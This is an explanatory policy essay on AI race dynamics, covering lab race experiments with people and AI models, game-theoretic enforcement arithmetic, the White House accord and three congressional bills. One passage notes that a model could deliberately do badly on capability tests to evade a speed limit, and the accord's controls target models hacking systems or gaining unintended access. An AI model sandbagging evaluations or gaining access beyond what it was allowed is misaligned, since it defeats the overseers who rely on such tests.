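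According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere when they asked for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The two requests are consistent, though, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could use either a rule or an enforceable agreement to slow down without falling behind. But companies hoping to save money by competing less would make the same requests.

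Antitrust specialists seem to prefer a smaller change. For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed experts whether safety agreements between AI companies need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted the antitrust agencies to explain what they would allow. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

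Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities. Most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but the developers would then have an outside enforcer.

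## How do people and AI models behave in simulated AI races?

Outsiders don't know what each outcome is worth to an AI company, so they can rarely tell from its behavior which game it is playing. In a laboratory race, the experimenter sets the payoffs and sees every move. Two studies from the summer of 2026 used the same race, one with people and one with AI models.

### The rules of the race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han used this race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two players each run a company:

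1. In every round, both choose at the same time between safe development, which moves a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps.
2. Each round also pays a few points. Two safe companies get 1 each, after paying for their precautions, and two unsafe companies get 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it has a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
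4. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points. If the two are level, they share the prize.
5. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose all its points. The chance of this is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development. The loser of the race faces no such risk.

The players don't know which round will be the last, which probably matters. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), AI models played a repeated game that could end in war, and every game with a known end led to conflict.

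Within a round, unsafe development is dominant by design, as racing is in a prisoner's dilemma. But a single round is really a deadlock, and only the risk of a setback can make mutual safety the better outcome. If each player makes the same choice in every round, the average payoffs for the whole race are:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
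| 60 percent | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90 percent | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The race would be a prisoner's dilemma if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 51 percent, but the experimenters tested only the three levels in the table.

Players can also change their choice from round to round, which restores the temptation to be unsafe. Against a rival that is always safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so it earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. Small cuts to safety also made full safety unstable in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues.

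### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Each person received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5. The 100-point prize was worth £2.

People chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Before collecting data, the experimenters predicted that people would choose more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but did not find this. They added the 10 percent level after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. A person's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict how often that person chose unsafe development.

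At the lowest risk level, people chose safe development 36 percent of the time. This is hard to explain, because constant unsafe development gives a player a higher payoff at that level whether the rival is always safe or always unsafe. Some people may have misunderstood the game, and others may have chosen the safe option because it was labelled "SAFE". Either reason could also explain some of the safe choices at higher risk levels.

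The experimenters found the other patterns only by exploring the data afterwards, so these need confirmation. The clearest is that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The odds of an unsafe choice were then about 2.4 times as high as after a safe move by the opponent. Someone who chose unsafe development half the time after a safe move would choose it about 70 percent of the time after an unsafe one.

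The estimated size of this effect depends on the method of analysis. A second analysis allowed each pair of players to have its own general level of unsafe play. For people who had just chosen safe development, the effect of the opponent's last move was then less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. But the experimenters matched people at random, so lasting differences between pairs may come from partners influencing each other. The second analysis therefore casts more doubt on whether people respond immediately to a rival's last move than on whether they respond to rivals at all.

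The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the study's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe development in a round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded people's first-round choices. Among people who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

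The rules also give a player who is behind a reason to play unsafely that a real company wouldn't have. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can collect the extra points at no risk. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player can even score more by losing on purpose. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a player who is safe once and unsafe from then on stays half a step behind and gets 16.6 points on average, compared with 6.8 for a player who is unsafe throughout.

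### What AI models did

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the same race. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, and Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds with the human study's data.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | How it played |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent | Mostly safe at every risk level |
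| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent | Usually started safe; its later choices tracked the opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent | Nearly always unsafe at the lowest risk level, almost never at the highest |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent | Mixed at every risk level |
| People | 56 percent | Anything from always safe to always unsafe |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73 percent | Always unsafe at the lowest risk level, about half the time at the highest |
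| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73 and 83 percent | Somewhat safer as the risk rose |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83 percent | Always unsafe at the lowest risk level, 70 percent of the time at the highest |

The "extreme policies" in the paper's subtitle are rules for choosing moves that keep a player to a narrow range of behaviour, often near one end of the scale. Most of the models played this way, while people covered almost the whole scale. "Extreme" doesn't mean that the models were especially reckless. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the races into 11 common patterns of play, and people produced all 11. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's play, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, because about half of its play fitted none of the patterns.

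This comparison is between 340 different people and one model playing many times, so it may overstate how much any one person's choices vary. One person who played 60 times might be just as predictable as Claude Opus 5.

Claude Opus 5's average of 33 percent implies that it almost never chose unsafe development at the middle risk level either. So it raced at 10 percent risk and developed safely at 60 and 90 percent, which at each level gives the highest payoff to two identical players who never change strategy. That works well against a copy of itself, but the experiment doesn't show what it would do against a rival that kept racing.

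The differences between companies' models partly match those found in an earlier study. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions by AI models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes Google's Gemini in that study as ruthless towards cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models as cooperative even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude as flexible. In the 2026 race, Gemini models were again the most aggressive and Claude Opus 5 adapted to the risk, but only one of the two OpenAI models was consistently cautious.

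These rates depend on the models' instructions. Pham and colleagues gave five of the seven models instructions that described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test only to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 percent. Stronger models may understand the race much better, but most of the seven were small, cheap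 versions of their makers' models, so the results are weak evidence of how the most capable AI would behave.

Adding players to the race had no clear effect on how often the models chose unsafe development. GPT-5-nano chose it 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. In these races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe more often when it was last than when it was leading, but the order reversed when its instructions described an executive who liked risk. Pham and colleagues suggest that the order reversed because unsafe development moves a company faster, so the players most inclined to choose it tend to end up in front. This effect also complicates any comparison between leaders and followers in the human data.

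### Predictions from evolutionary models

Han had studied such races for years with mathematical models in which the strategies that earn the most spread as players copy them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares players who are always safe, always unsafe, or safe until a rival is unsafe. If the prize is large and close, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, players earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe once the risk of a setback is above 33 percent. But unsafe play still spreads at any risk below 78 percent, because an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one. With five players, that threshold rises to 94 percent. If the prize is far off, the income from each round matters more, and unsafe play spreads only when both the risk and the chance of getting caught are low.

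The 2026 data don't show the sharp change that these models predict. With two players, a 60 percent risk is inside the range where unsafe play should spread and a 90 percent risk is above it, yet people behaved almost identically at the two levels. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a version of the model for their own experiment, adding players who start unsafe and then copy their opponent. At its main settings, it predicts unsafe play 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk level, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. It matched people's behaviour better only when they assumed that players often change strategy at random and copy successful strategies much less reliably. The data do support the models in that some players' choices depend on what their rivals do.

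### From players to companies

Although unsafe development was dominant within a round, people chose safe development about four times in ten, and more often after their opponent had done so. This is evidence against treating racing as unconditional. It doesn't show that AI companies are in a stag hunt, because the experimenters chose payoffs much like those of a stag hunt at the two higher risk levels. But it does suggest that when both players benefit from mutual safety, one player's caution or recklessness can encourage the same in another.

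In the experiment, a setback hurts only the player who suffers it, whereas a catastrophe would also hurt rivals and the public. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that many of the most severe risks from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, which would make the experiment's setback more realistic. When Han and colleagues let a setback destroy a safe rival's earnings too, their results for short races hardly changed, because a rival that loses the prize has little else to lose. But players in these races can't harm anyone outside the game, so the experiments can't show how much a developer would care about harming the public.

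The players also had only £2 at stake, so they could be generous, careless or curious without losing much. An executive with billions of dollars at stake might race more consistently, or might be far more careful if a setback could kill people. Executives also answer to investors and staff, and they can talk to their rivals, which the players couldn't do.

The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* comes closer to those conditions. Players act as governments and AI companies, and can negotiate, spy on each other and sign agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 of these games between 2020 and 2024. The companies usually ended up in a race, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Deception was common even when players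 agreed to slow down. Cooperation usually came about only when a government imposed it, for instance by taking over the companies or forming partnerships with them. These findings are the organisers' impressions rather than measurements, and the organisers designed the game to resemble a race.

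## What would outside enforcement have to do, and do current agreements do it?

If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, an outside enforcer has to penalize racing by more than a developer gains from it. A developer that races gains T − R if its rival holds back and P − S if its rival also races. The expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, must exceed the larger of these gains. If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the gains are 2 and 1, so the expected penalty must exceed 2. If the enforcer catches a racing developer 40 percent of the time, the fine must exceed 2/0.4, or 5.

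### What it takes to deter a developer

A fine would have to be very large to deter a developer from breaking an agreement. If breaking it earns a six-month lead worth $5 billion to $10 billion, and the chance of detection is 40 percent, the fine would have to be at least $12.5 billion to $25 billion. A 10 percent chance of a permanent lead might be worth $120 billion to a company valued at $1.2 trillion, so at the same chance of detection the fine would have to exceed $300 billion. A company that had won such a lead might also be too powerful to fine, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to collect the money.

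An enforcer would therefore want to stop a developer early rather than punish it afterwards. But the power to stop it is not enough either. Suppose the enforcer catches a cheater 40 percent of the time, early enough to force it back to restraint. The cheater gets 3 if caught, the same as if it had never cheated, and 5 if not. It averages 4.2, so it still does better by cheating. Adding a fine of more than 3 removes that advantage, whereas without early stopping the fine would have to exceed 5. If the enforcer catches 90 percent of cheaters in time, a fine of 0.23 is enough.

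Fining developers that obey weakens the deterrent. If the enforcer mistakenly fines 5 percent of them, racing raises the chance of a fine by only 35 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 5.7 to deter racing.

The penalty must also apply to speed. A developer that has to run more safety tests, but can otherwise go as fast as it likes, still gains by getting ahead.

Finally, the rule has to cover every developer able to take the lead. A large enough fine will make the covered developers hold back even if one rival is exempt. But each of them then gets 0 while the exempt rival gets 5, which is worse for them than the 1 each would get if everyone raced. So developers that would welcome a rule covering everyone have good reason to oppose one that exempts a rival.

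### The White House accord

The main agreement between the American companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. It sets out four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

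1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
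4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for safety.

The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, as Gan points out when he applies his model to it. Its text says only that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei and Zuckerberg both described it as a start. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the Trump adviser David Sacks seemed to think the job was done and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

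The accord comes closest to meeting the requirement for detection. An outside auditor is better placed than a rival to learn what a company is training, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire one. But the auditor's job is to check the safety controls, not the pace of development, and Gan notes that the companies don't have to publish the results. The accord also has no Chinese signatories. The leading American developers have signed it, but companies such as Moonshot AI, which made some of the best open-weight models of 2026, have not.

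The accord may still prevent accidents that a company has selfish reasons to avoid, such as break-ins by its own agents. A company has much less reason to let an auditor's findings delay a model while a rival catches up. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups warned senators that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for binding government standards (ARI, 2026).

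### How much can safety rules do without a speed limit?

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer can still choose how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable and gains as much as before by finishing early. Three racing developers still spend half of their computing power on capability research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

Audits might make companies put more effort into safety, though. Gan tests how much this could achieve by making every developer spend more of its computing power on safety research than the 5 percent he normally assumes.

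| Computing power spent on safety | Spent on capability research when racing | Catastrophe when racing | Catastrophe under the best common speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 67.5 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 25 percent | 75 percent | 53.6 percent | 4.1 percent |

In Gan's model, safer development makes speed less dangerous, so the developers go faster. When 25 percent of their computing power goes to safety, they put all the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. No real company could do that for long, because it would have no revenue. The developers do it because serving customers has no value in the model, so the model probably exaggerates how much of the benefit of safer development a faster race would cancel.

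A fall of 21 percentage points is still a large benefit. By Gan's figures, the chance of catastrophe would be 52 percent if every developer kept its safety share at 5 percent but could spend only 10 percent of its computing power on capability research. So five times as much safety research lowers the risk about as much as a fivefold cut in capability research. But a limit on capability research can lower the risk much further. Under the best common rule, the risk is below 6 percent even without the extra safety research, which would remove less than two percentage points of it.

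The accord doesn't set any minimum for safety research, so 25 percent is a generous guess at its effect. But Gan does not model the audits. An auditor who found a dangerous flaw and got the company to fix it could reduce the risk without any change in the research budget.

A government could also limit risk instead of speed. Gan takes one of his inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. The group judged that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, though that is its opinion and not a result of the model. The idea is sensible, because a developer under a risk cap has to slow down when its safety work falls behind and can go faster when that work catches up. But the developer also has a strong incentive to persuade the assessors that the risk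 is low.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's November essay goes well beyond the accord he had signed. It proposes legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier development as a whole and set speed limits to keep AI systems from building better AI systems without people. These limits would address the conduct that companies gain from, and the embedded evaluators would help detect violations.

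Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators could see a training run months before the public saw the model, which matters because secrecy makes cheating on a slowdown profitable. If they raised the chance of catching a racing developer from 40 to 80 percent, the fine needed in the example would fall from 5 to 2.5. Without a fine or a power to halt development, though, the evaluators could only report what they saw.

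Anthropic's evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argued in September that the law should require independent monitors at every company, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanent examiners like those who oversee big banks and nuclear power plants. It points out that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being made.

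Trump doubts that this would work for AI, because the models are so complex. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters (quoted by Duball). That is a good objection to having inspectors certify that a model is safe. It is a weaker objection to a speed limit, because an inspector can find out what a company's computers are doing without understanding how its models work.

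A strict speed limit would be hard to police. In Gan's model, the best common rule lets developers use only 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research. A developer that secretly devoted 7.7 percent would finish in 30 months instead of 69. It could hide that research among the customer and safety work that legitimately used more than 90 percent of its computing power. A mild limit is easier to check, but cutting research from 50 to 25 percent of computing power delays the finish by only about four months, partly because each developer's computing power doubles every six months.

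An enforcer could instead limit the growth of capabilities and measure it with tests. But a model could do badly on purpose, or the company could never submit it for testing.

Companies can also capture a regulator because it needs their knowledge to do its job. A captured regulator might avoid looking for violations, which lowers the chance of detection, or write rules that bind only the weaker competitors.

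Anthropic's lobbying gives some grounds for worry. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. Amodei published his proposal for speed limits the following month. Anthropic may have changed its mind, perhaps because of the criticism, or it may have been asking for what it thought could pass. Either way, lawmakers should judge the company by the bills it proposes to them as well as by its chief executive's essays.

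### The bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, and none was law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ most on speed and on who checks the models.

| Bill | What it requires | Who checks | Limit on speed |
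|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised version) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | None |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | None directly; a refusal delays release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, discussion draft) | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator may set one |

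The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, with Trahan, a Democrat, among its first cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it combined audits, incident reports and risk assessments with uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as the other two bills do. This gives some protection against regulatory capture, because a company that won over the federal regulator would still have to obey the states. But existing state laws wouldn't slow anyone down much. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains.

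The MONITOR Act would go further by requiring a licence for each release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A company whose model failed would lose sales until it fixed the problem, which lowers the payoff from rushing. But it could keep training and use the unreleased model to help build the next one. Delaying release therefore does little to reduce the temptation to rush for a developer that hopes to win by automating its own research.

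Only the SAFE AI Act deals with development directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development. It could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Because evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, a developer could not escape the rules by keeping its best model internal.

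The bill would also include civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. This combination works best in the arithmetic above, provided the fines are large enough. Fines of a few million dollars would not deter a company that expected to gain billions.

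Under the draft, developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models cause other people. Liability makes a company count some of the harm it would otherwise ignore, but only up to what it can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but if the company is worth $1.2 trillion, its expected payment is at most $12 billion.

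The draft has two large gaps. First, it lets the regulator limit speed but doesn't require it to, so a timid or captured regulator could leave the race as it is. Second, most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. The whole race in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months, so even if Congress passed the bill on the first day, most of its rules would take effect only as the race ended.

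### Developers outside the rule

No American law can bind a Chinese developer working in China, and no regulator can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If American companies slowed down and their foreign rivals didn't, the rivals would catch up within months and then set the pace. Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. He welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident reporting hotline between the two countries. A hotline would let them tell each other about accidents, but it wouldn't let either check how fast the other is developing AI.

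The benefit of a partial rule depends on where the danger comes from. If each developer's project adds its own risk, a rule that covers most developers helps a great deal. Suppose a rule held two of Gan's three developers to the pace that the best common rule would set, while the third went on as before. By his formulas, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 39 percent, half the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. The third developer might even slow down, since nobody would be close behind it.

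If only the most advanced AI is dangerous, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a partial rule mainly delays advances at the frontier. When the exempt developer is four months behind, the others can hold the frontier still for about four months before being overtaken. The delay could last longer if the exempt developer had been learning from the leaders' models, because it would have less to copy. Even four months would have some value, especially if the companies used it for safety work they would otherwise have skipped. After that, the exempt developer would be in front and the rule would no longer slow the frontier.

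The existence of Chinese developers is a good argument against a long American slowdown with no exit, but a poor argument for ruling out every slowdown. A law could loosen its limits on the companies it covers if an exempt rival came within, say, two months of the frontier. Those companies would then have less reason to fight the law, but they would have a reason to exaggerate how close the rival was.

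### What if the game is a stag hunt or a deadlock?

In a stag hunt, proof that rivals are holding back matters more to a developer than the threat of a fine. With payoffs of 2, 3, 1 and 0, a developer does better by holding back only if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will too. Embedded evaluators might provide that assurance if they measured the speed of development and shared the results with rival companies. The accord doesn't require its auditors to do either, so it falls short of even this easier task.

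A small penalty would still help. An expected fine of 0.5 would lower the confidence each developer needs from 50 to 25 percent, and a fine above 1 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. An enforcer that isn't sure whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to include penalties, because developers in a stag hunt would rarely have to pay them.

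A deadlock is much harder to police. With payoffs of 5, 1, 3 and 0, a developer gains 4 by racing against a restrained rival and 3 by racing against a racing one, so the expected penalty has to exceed 4, twice the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma want the enforcer to catch their rivals and have a reason to report them, but companies in a deadlock would all prefer to have no rule, so they might lobby together against the law or move their work abroad. The government would need its own inspectors and its own estimates of the danger, and it would have to justify the rule by the risk to the public, since the companies would be worse off.

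Developers may have different payoffs, so a fine large enough to deter most of them may be too small to deter the one most tempted to race. If that developer raced anyway, the others would again have to choose between holding back while a competitor races and paying the fine to race too.
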